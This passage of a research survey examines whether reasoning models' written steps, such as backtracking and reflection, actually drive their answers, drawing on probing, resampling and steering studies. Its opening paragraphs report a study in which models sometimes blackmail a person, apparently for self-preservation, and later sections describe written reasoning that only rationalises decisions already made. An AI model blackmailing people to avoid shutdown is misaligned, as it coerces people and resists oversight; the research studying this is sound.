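If the model keeps writing after a step is deleted, it may write the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, then calculated the idea's importance from those traces alone. The main test, run on four models including DeepSeek-R1, was a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves.

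All kinds of sentences had similar importance by the original measure, but planning sentences stood out as more important once the ideas were fully absent. Statements about self-preservation, such as the model's survival taking precedence over ethics, had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove. So the sentences that most resemble a motive had almost no effect on the decision, although a similar motive could still exist in the model's activations.

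Macar and colleagues also found that editing a trace by hand can make a thought's effect look smaller than it is. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or suggested alternatives to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces barely changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences with the same meaning that the models had produced themselves through resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit what they had been writing.

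### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, allow for redundancy by testing each step twice. They change the numbers in a step by up to 3, force an answer straight after it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

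TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

For example, altering a step that checks an earlier result might lower the model's confidence only from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact. When the earlier steps are also altered, it might lower confidence from 60% to 20%. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. A test that altered only the check would have found only the 0.01 drop.

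Zhao and colleagues regard steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% were for Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one trace, the model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated it more precisely, and got 4.14 again. The recalculation had almost no effect on its confidence.

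These shares are probably too high. The score relies on forced answers, so it can miss a step whose effect comes later. In the middle of a long calculation, the model may have almost no confidence in its eventual answer, whether or not the number in the current step is wrong. That step then scores close to zero even if everything after it depends on the number. Calculations made up most of the low-scoring steps.

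The scores were still useful for shortening traces. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy mostly held up, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But the model may still have needed the low-scoring steps to write the others. A training experiment suggests more directly that a model can do without them. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

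### Reflection after the first answer

Much of the text that has little effect comes after the model has reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark every candidate answer in traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

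The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers were already right. On the relatively easy MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% for first answers to 97.4% for final answers, so reflection removed about two-thirds of the errors. Some of these corrections may not be real, though, since human reviewers rejected about 6% of the marked candidates. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%.

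Most of the models also reflected more on easy problems. Qwen3-8B produced about seven candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and about four on the harder AIME 2024. Traces from easy problems will therefore contain a lot of text that only confirms an answer.

Reflection had a larger effect as training data. Kang and colleagues trained ordinary Llama and Qwen models on traces that stopped at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, almost entirely because their *first* answers were better. Traces that contained corrections were no better for training than traces that only confirmed a right answer. During reinforcement learning, two other models improved their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while their gains from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. If reinforcement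 learning taught these models to search better, most of that search must happen before the first answer.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, including before the first answer. In their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with such a change were right 2.6% of the time and other traces 16.4%. Much of this gap comes from combining different tasks. More than four-fifths of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared traces for the same problem. Even when the model was uncertain, its own changes of strategy did not reliably help.

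Prompting the model to try again produced an average gain of 8.4 points across all the mathematics answers, and a larger gain where the model had been most uncertain. The benefit was tiny in crosswords and negligible in the puzzles.

The mathematics results imply that reconsidering corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and introduced errors into about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because most of the first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that was usually right would become less accurate if it reconsidered every answer. Prompting it to reconsider only when it is uncertain would avoid some of those errors.

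### The commitment boundary

Forced answers can also show when a model first has enough text to answer correctly. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on grade-school problems and MATH-500, using only traces that ended in the right answer. On average, the models could answer correctly without the last 61–93% of their steps. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough in at least half the traces.

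A single opening step is unlikely to contain a search, so the models could probably have answered many of these questions with no written reasoning. QwQ-32B typically needed one step on MATH-500, but a smaller group of traces needed far more, which raised its average to 7.2. On the benchmark's hardest problems, the share of unnecessary steps fell to 46–85%.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They kept only questions that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and for which the trace substantially raised the model's confidence. They then forced the model to answer after every sentence of the trace.

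Confidence usually rose in one large jump, called the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. This is compatible with the gradual rise in accuracy that Ballon and colleagues found, because averaging traces that jump at different points produces a smooth curve.

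Before the boundary, the models sometimes became confident in one answer and then dropped it for another. gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when this happened. After the boundary, the model often still wrote that it was unsure or needed to check, but its confidence in the answer stayed high.

To test the two parts, the researchers randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems.

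| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison slightly favours the later text, because when the researchers altered it, the model could still read the intact text before the boundary. When they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so bad later checks can mislead the model even if it doesn't need them.

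Scalena and colleagues used a probe on the model's activations to detect the boundary and stop the reasoning there. This shortened traces by up to 55%, with the largest reduction for Gemma on MATH-500. The loss in accuracy depended on how early the model stopped. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full-trace accuracy with 39% of the tokens cut, and 98% with 26% cut. On logic puzzles, cutting only 6% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

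A jump followed by checking that doesn't change the answer is compatible with the search view, since a search is over once it reaches its goal. But a calculation with no search in it would also produce a jump when it reached the result, so the abandoned guesses are better evidence of search than the jump is.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which traces, or which parts of them, each study counted.

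| Study | Models | Tasks | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Two models of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Ten hard mathematics problems | Sentences written before the answer settled |
| Ballon and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 to 14 billion) and gpt-oss | Multiple-choice questions in science and other fields | Traces cut at every tenth, on all questions |
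| Zhao and colleagues | Eleven models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion | Mostly mathematics | The immediate effect of each step |
| *First Try Matters* | Eight models, from 7 to 685 billion | Five sets of mathematics problems | Text after the first answer |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 (1.5 to 8 billion) | Mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles | Changes of strategy anywhere in the trace |
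| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two smaller models | Grade-school and competition mathematics | Unneeded steps at the end of correct traces |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B | Mathematics, logic and science | Questions that the model got wrong without reasoning |

In the Countdown trace for 2, 3 and 5, the first candidate answer comes in the last line, because the failed totals 13, 7, 11 and 1 are not candidate answers. The method in *First Try Matters* would therefore find no reflection in this trace, even though almost all of it is search. So the paper's results are compatible with those of Bogdan and colleagues, who found that backtracking matters before the model has settled on an answer.

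The results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro are harder to reconcile with the idea that the search is useful, because they include early changes of strategy. But these results are only correlations. Bogdan and colleagues, by contrast, compared different continuations from the same point in a trace, though for only ten problems.

### Whether explored results guide later steps

A search also has to use what it finds to decide what to do next. Bogdan and colleagues looked for this by measuring how much one sentence raises the probability of a later one. In one trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights and wrote that the difference was 89. That sentence raised the probability of various later checks by 16 to 28 percentage points. The next sentence, where the model remarked that the difference seemed large,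 raised the probability of most of those checks by about 25 points or more.

So the result did affect what the model did next, but the checks didn't help. There are 188 fours. The model had missed one in the units place, and the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

Influences that the trace never mentions can affect backtracking too. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. They then took traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and had the model continue from partial versions of them, without the hint in the prompt. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the text, including whether to backtrack.

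None of these experiments changed the result of an explored branch to see whether the model would then choose differently. Deleting branches from four-in-a-row traces was the closest test, but it left written verdicts in place. Editing a result in the Countdown trace by hand might not work either, because models often override text that doesn't fit. Resampling could reduce both problems. An experimenter could have a model evaluate the same branch many times and compare the moves it chose after reaching different results.

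## Comparing backtracking with the model's internal confidence

If backtracking reflects a real change of mind, a reasoning model should write "wait" mostly when its estimate of the answer is uncertain or changing, whereas a model that writes the word only out of habit should use it just as often when its answer is settled. To check this, researchers can measure the estimate independently of what the model writes, either by forcing early answers or by using a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's activations.

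A complete mismatch between backtracking and the model's internal confidence would be strong evidence for the pattern view. But a match wouldn't prove that the model is searching, because a model could write "wait" whenever it is unsure and gain nothing from it.

### Predicting the answer partway through a trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recalling a fact, and from GPQA-Diamond, which usually require several steps of reasoning. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from the first part of its trace:

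- *An attention probe* read the activations for all the text so far and learned which tokens to give the most weight.
- *Forced answers* came from the model itself.
- *A reader model*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text and named the answer the model seemed to be settling on, or none if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU, the attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right 32% of the time, barely better than chance, so the information seems to be concentrated at certain tokens.

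The attention probe and the forced answers were accurate on MMLU almost from the start of the trace, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern *performative* reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already predictable. To measure it, they compared how fast the accuracy of each method rises over the trace:

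performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

Suppose position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, and the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the reader's rises from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so performativity is 0.4. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answers and reader |
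|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figure of 0.417 means that the reader was gaining accuracy much faster than the probe, because the probe had little left to gain. It does not mean that 41.7% of the trace is performative. A figure near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate, as they would if the model were working out its answer in the text. But the figure would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout. The reader also had instructions to withhold a prediction when in doubt, which lowers its early accuracy and probably raises the MMLU figures.

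The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for gpt-oss. Scalena and colleagues found that how early the answer settled depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Model size also matters. In the smallest model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

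A model can also settle on an action before it starts to write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision. In those cases, the written reasoning looks more like an explanation of a decision already made than a search for one.

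### Backtracking in confident and unconfident traces

Boppana and colleagues next had Gemini mark three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They called a trace high-confidence if the probe's probability for the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss's 514 were high-confidence.

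| Turning points per 100 steps | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all kinds | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracking only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, all kinds | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, backtracking only | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The paper's abstract describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but high-confidence traces still had roughly half as many per step as the less confident traces, which the paper groups as "other". That group is also broader than the abstract suggests, since it includes any trace in which the probability was ever below 90%, even if it barely changed.

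These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models write "wait" regardless of their internal state. But they could also arise if a model has learned that text about difficult questions contains more second thoughts, because difficult questions also make the model less confident. It would then write "wait" more often in traces where its confidence is lower, even if the answer it favors internally never changes when it writes the word.

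Evidence from individual steps could separate these explanations, but it is inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a reconsideration was twice as likely in the ten steps after a shift as in other ten-step stretches. This was not true on GPQA-Diamond, where one would expect more real reasoning. With gpt-oss, turning points tended to come before shifts, as if writing the doubt helped cause them. The results changed substantially with the window length and threshold, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple pattern.

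Even the doubling on MMLU may partly reflect differences between traces. A high-confidence trace has few large shifts and few reconsiderations, so pooling it with other traces makes shifts and reconsiderations look related even if they are unrelated within each trace. It would be better to compare different points within the same trace.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the extremes. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed above 90% from the start. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it first favoured an answer based on Python 2, and the probe put that answer at about 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

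### Copying the word without the timing

The amount of training may affect whether a model writes "wait" at useful moments. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on about 800,000 examples. The other, s1.1-32B, was trained on only about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Hwang and colleagues classified each "wait" by whether it came before or after the largest jump in the right answer's probability, a point much like the commitment boundary. A "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to lead to a rise of more than 80 points in the distilled model as in s1.1, which wrote about 1.5 times as many of them. If each trace has only one jump, the extra "waits" alone would reduce s1.1's success rate per "wait" to about two-thirds of the distilled model's, but it was about a quarter. So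 s1.1 seems to have learned to write "wait" better than it learned when to write it.

The researchers also stopped the models from using the words most typical of their wrong traces, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, another extensively trained model. For s1.1, it rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The banned words included ordinary ones like "if" and "in", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. Still, the results suggest that the same phrase can be useful in one model and mostly imitation in another.

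### Steering the model's confidence

The studies above mostly compare confidence and backtracking as they occur. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' confidence and observed the effect on backtracking. They collected about 9,400 traces on mathematics, science and general knowledge from Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3 32B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

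They looked at *answer proposals*, sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. For mathematics problems, a language model first listed every answer that the trace proposed, including rejected ones. A program then tagged every sentence containing one of those answers, and the language model picked out the real proposals, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" but not "Let me make sure 12 is correct." For multiple-choice questions, the program tagged sentences that contained an option letter. When the researchers checked the selected sentences against 60 traces they had marked by hand, about 90% were correct.

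The models made 6 to 10 proposals per trace on average, but 84–89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" came directly after 52–62% of the proposals made partway through a trace, usually before the model proposed the same answer again. This matches the finding in *First Try Matters* that reflection rarely changes the answer, though this count also leaves out anything before the first proposal.

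A backtracking word such as "wait" followed fewer than 2% of final proposals. The contrast with earlier proposals is partly due to the definitions, because a model that writes "wait" usually goes on to propose another answer, so the earlier proposal is no longer the final one.

The researchers interrupted the model after each proposal and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. These ratings were only weakly related to whether the model then stopped. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all proposals, out of a possible maximum of 0.59, and almost zero in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

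The activations behind the ratings were more useful. Cheng and colleagues averaged the activations for 100 high-confidence proposals and for 100 low-confidence ones, and subtracted:

v = (mean activation, high confidence) − (mean activation, low confidence)

The result is a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They added it at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that a backtracking word would come next. Steering towards low confidence raised this probability by 36–42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22–34 points.

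A more obvious way to control backtracking is to use the vector obtained by subtracting the average activation at intermediate proposals from the average at final ones. This vector changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but it hardly changed the confidence ratings, and the two vectors were almost perpendicular. So the confidence vector does more than control whether the model writes "wait". It seems to affect something earlier in the process that influences both how the model rates its answer and whether it continues.

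Confidence tends to rise over a trace, so the researchers also checked whether the vector only detected position in the trace. A vector rebuilt from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

Steering continuously after an intermediate proposal changed the rest of the trace. Raising confidence led the models to write about 1,300 fewer tokens and make four fewer proposals, while lowering it led them to write about 2,500 more tokens and make nearly five more proposals. Overall accuracy barely changed in either case.

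If backtracking is a useful part of a search, making a model less confident should help it escape wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on questions that the model could get either right or wrong, judging by other proposals or attempts.

| Model | Steering | Wrong proposals later corrected | Right proposals later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Lower confidence | 18% | 9% |
| | None | 16% | 7% |
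| | Higher confidence | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Lower confidence | 18% | 13% |
| | None | 16% | 12% |
| | Higher confidence | 15% | 12% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Lower confidence | 19% | 13% |
| | None | 17% | 9% |
| | Higher confidence | 14% | 6% |

The additional backtracking corrected a few more errors but lost about as many right answers. Each group had only 40 to 68 proposals, so the small differences may be due to chance. But backtracking clearly didn't become much more useful as it increased. The experiment therefore supports a link between doubt and backtracking, but it doesn't show that backtracking leads to better answers.

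Backtracking may matter more earlier in the trace. When the researchers weakly steered Olmo towards high confidence from the first token, its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they began steering after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. This fits the idea that the model does some of its useful reconsidering before it has a candidate answer, although the test had only 30 problems.

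### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They generated 300 traces with the reasoning model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same traces through both models and calculated a steering vector from each, using the activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. These tokens were usually near the start of the previous sentence, so the vectors captured something present before the model wrote "wait".

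The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack much more often. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

If the base model already represents something that can trigger backtracking, training didn't have to create that representation and may instead have taught the model to backtrack in response to it. This would help explain how 1,000 traces can be enough to teach a model to write "wait". It also fits the comparison in *Oops, Wait*, since learning to write "wait" in response to a signal is different from learning exactly when backtracking will help.

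*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a more ambitious version of this idea. The base model writes the text, while a classifier derived from the reasoning model determines when to switch on steering vectors for behaviours such as backtracking. If the combination performed like the reasoning model, training would mainly have taught the model when to use abilities it already had. However, the steering vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next words, so they could supply some ability the base model lacks.

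Ward and colleagues studied one small model, and their vector explains only part of its backtracking. The vector was present throughout the traces, often where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% with strong steering. Steering therefore probably added some uses of "wait" that did not accompany backtracking.

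### What probes and steering can miss

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the limitations of probes before reasoning models existed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three that remain. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, it may find information that later layers never use, or, if it is powerful, it may find patterns in noise.

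Boppana and colleagues tried to rule out the last possibility by training their probe on random labels, after which it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because no probe trained on random labels could predict answers to new questions. The forced answers are better evidence because they show that the model itself can produce the answer early, so the information is available to the model and not only to the probe.

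Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe uses can differ from the information the model uses. They had Gemma-2-9B judge statements true or false under instructions to deceive, and broke its activations into thousands of features. Only two of the 16 features that aligned best with a truth probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

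Even when an answer appears early in the activations, the model may also not have solved the problem yet. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction for the answer from a model's activations on logic problems with invented words. The model kept its sentence structure but cut the answer word short, writing "impu" for "impus". Such a direction may represent a word the model is likely to write, whether or not it has worked out why that word is right.

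Steering has a different weakness because a vector can represent something broader than its label. Ward and colleagues found that their vector did not directly make "wait" a more likely next word, and they suspect it represents a more abstract concept. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, while its text remained coherent. Perhaps the model backtracks when something seems wrong, and both the noise and the vector produce that condition. The word "wait" also covers several behaviours. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features that make "wait" more or less likely in the same reasoning model, and links them to restarting, recalling facts, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

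Steering can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. At full strength, the vector that Cheng and colleagues added was as long as a typical activation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost certainly matches none that any prompt could produce. Possible prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a push in almost any direction will miss them all. Even a tiny push would prevent an exact match, so the theorem doesn't show that a steered model behaves unnaturally, only that its behaviour needs separate evidence from unsteered traces.

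Cheng and colleagues found that, without any steering, the further a model's activations lay in the high-confidence direction, the less likely it was to write a backtracking word next, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68 in the three models. In Olmo and Qwen, both trained with reinforcement learning, the same measure also predicted whether the model would stop at that answer (0.49 and 0.64). It didn't predict stopping in the distilled model, which learned from another model's traces. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the connection between confidence and the decision to stop. They could test this by measuring the connection at several stages of training.

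## Looking for plans inside the network before they are written

Researchers have also looked for *latent planning*, which takes place in a model's activations rather than in its written text. If a network can work out a long plan internally, its written exploration may only restate a plan it already has. But if it can look only a few steps ahead, any long search has to run through the text.

The design of transformers gives a reason to expect a limit on how many dependent steps a model can work through before writing anything down. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a calculation that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. The only way to get a result back to the first layer is to write it down as a token. Filler, like the dots in the New York University experiment, lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer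 chain of steps that depend on each other.

### Planning one word ahead

The best-known example of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model reached the word. When they altered this representation, the model wrote a different ending and different words leading up to it.

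Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this example into a definition. A model plans latently if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a lead-in that suits the word.

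The definition requires causal effects because much text is predictable without a plan. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several numbers ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the series. Forward planning alone isn't enough either. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin".

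A model could meet both conditions without comparing any alternatives, so latent planning in this sense falls short of search.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences in which a small word depends on a later one.

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
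| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

The researchers split the activations into features using *transcoders*, networks that approximate part of each layer while keeping most features at zero, so each active feature tends to represent one concept. They then traced which features strengthened which others. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" strengthened features for choosing between "a" and "an", which then produced "an". This model got more than 80% of the "an" sentences right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

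Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the models worse at these sentences. Multiplying the features by five fixed many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which a model can get right by always choosing the more common article.

When the researchers froze all the other features, boosting the "accountant" features hurt about as often as it helped, which suggests that these features don't simply promote "an" directly. Some of the smaller models could calculate that one dog was left and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their errors weren't all failures to work out the answer.

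Spanish articles gave weaker results. In all three tasks, the plan extends only about a word ahead, far less than planning a reasoning trace would require.

### Planning a rhyme

Couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen3 models did less of this than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Qwen3 model found a rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. It usually began the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active, and the model then took the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

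To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each new second line and had the steered model supply it again. If the model had written the new line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have led to it more often than the original line did. It didn't, so the models planned forward but hardly backward.

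A small minority of couplets were exceptions. They involved a feature for a specific word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model that predicts "a" where the training text has "an" is still given "an" before it has to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so reasoning models may be under more pressure to plan than the models in this experiment.

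In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store a rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those one token later.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although the probe had found the rhyme there too, so this is another case of a probe finding information that the model doesn't use. These two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, which is reasonable because the word stays in the text, where they can look it up. We can therefore infer little from this result about tasks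 in which the needed information isn't already written down.

In Gemma, most of the effect passed through five attention heads, which move information between token positions. Giving only these five heads the other rhyme changed 57% of the endings. The estimates come from just five pairs of couplets, and the 63% figure varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The experiment measured only the rhyme, so it is evidence of forward planning but not of backward planning.

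### Counting the steps

A rhyme requires the model to remember one sound. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, instead measured how many dependent steps a model can complete before it writes anything. They used star graphs like this one:

```
             4 --- 9 --- 2
           /
  start 7 --- 1 --- 5 --- 8 target
           \
             3 --- 6 --- 10
```

The model receives the links, the start and the target, and must immediately name the first node on the way to the target, here 1. The three branches look the same from the start, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The model can find the answer by working backwards from the target, 8, to 5 and then to 1. The depth is the number of nodes on each branch, here three. At a depth of two, the answer is the node next to the target, so the researchers started at three.

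They trained each model on a single depth and only on the final answer, so no model could learn short paths first and build up to longer ones. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they tested it by prompting, with its written reasoning turned off.

| Model | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
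| GPT-5.4, no examples in the prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Fine-tuned models tested on deeper graphs than they had trained on | 8 |

These figures are generous, because a depth counted if a model did clearly better than chance with at least one number of branches. Larger models handled more branches but gained little depth. Graph size doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' failures, since a graph with two branches of six nodes has only 13 nodes, and models trained on graphs of that depth still did no better than chance.

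When models learned to write out the path back from the target, they solved graphs with a depth of 20, the greatest tested, after only 20 training updates. This is strong evidence that writing lets these models carry out a plan that they didn't learn to carry out internally. However, the written training also taught the method step by step, so the two kinds of training differ both in where the model does the work and in how much help it gets learning the method.

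The ceiling is partly due to how the models were trained. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite earlier experiments in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps internally after training on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs. They conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the method when only complete success counts. That obstacle may be smaller for familiar kinds of problems, because ordinary training data includes both easy and hard versions of many of them.

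The models' mistakes suggest that they worked backwards. When Qwen2.5-7B failed, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the start, as if it had begun at the target and stopped too soon. But working backwards through a star graph never leads to a fork, so the model doesn't have to compare branches. The depths in the table measure the number of lookups in a chain. A search that had to compare several branches would probably not reach as deep.

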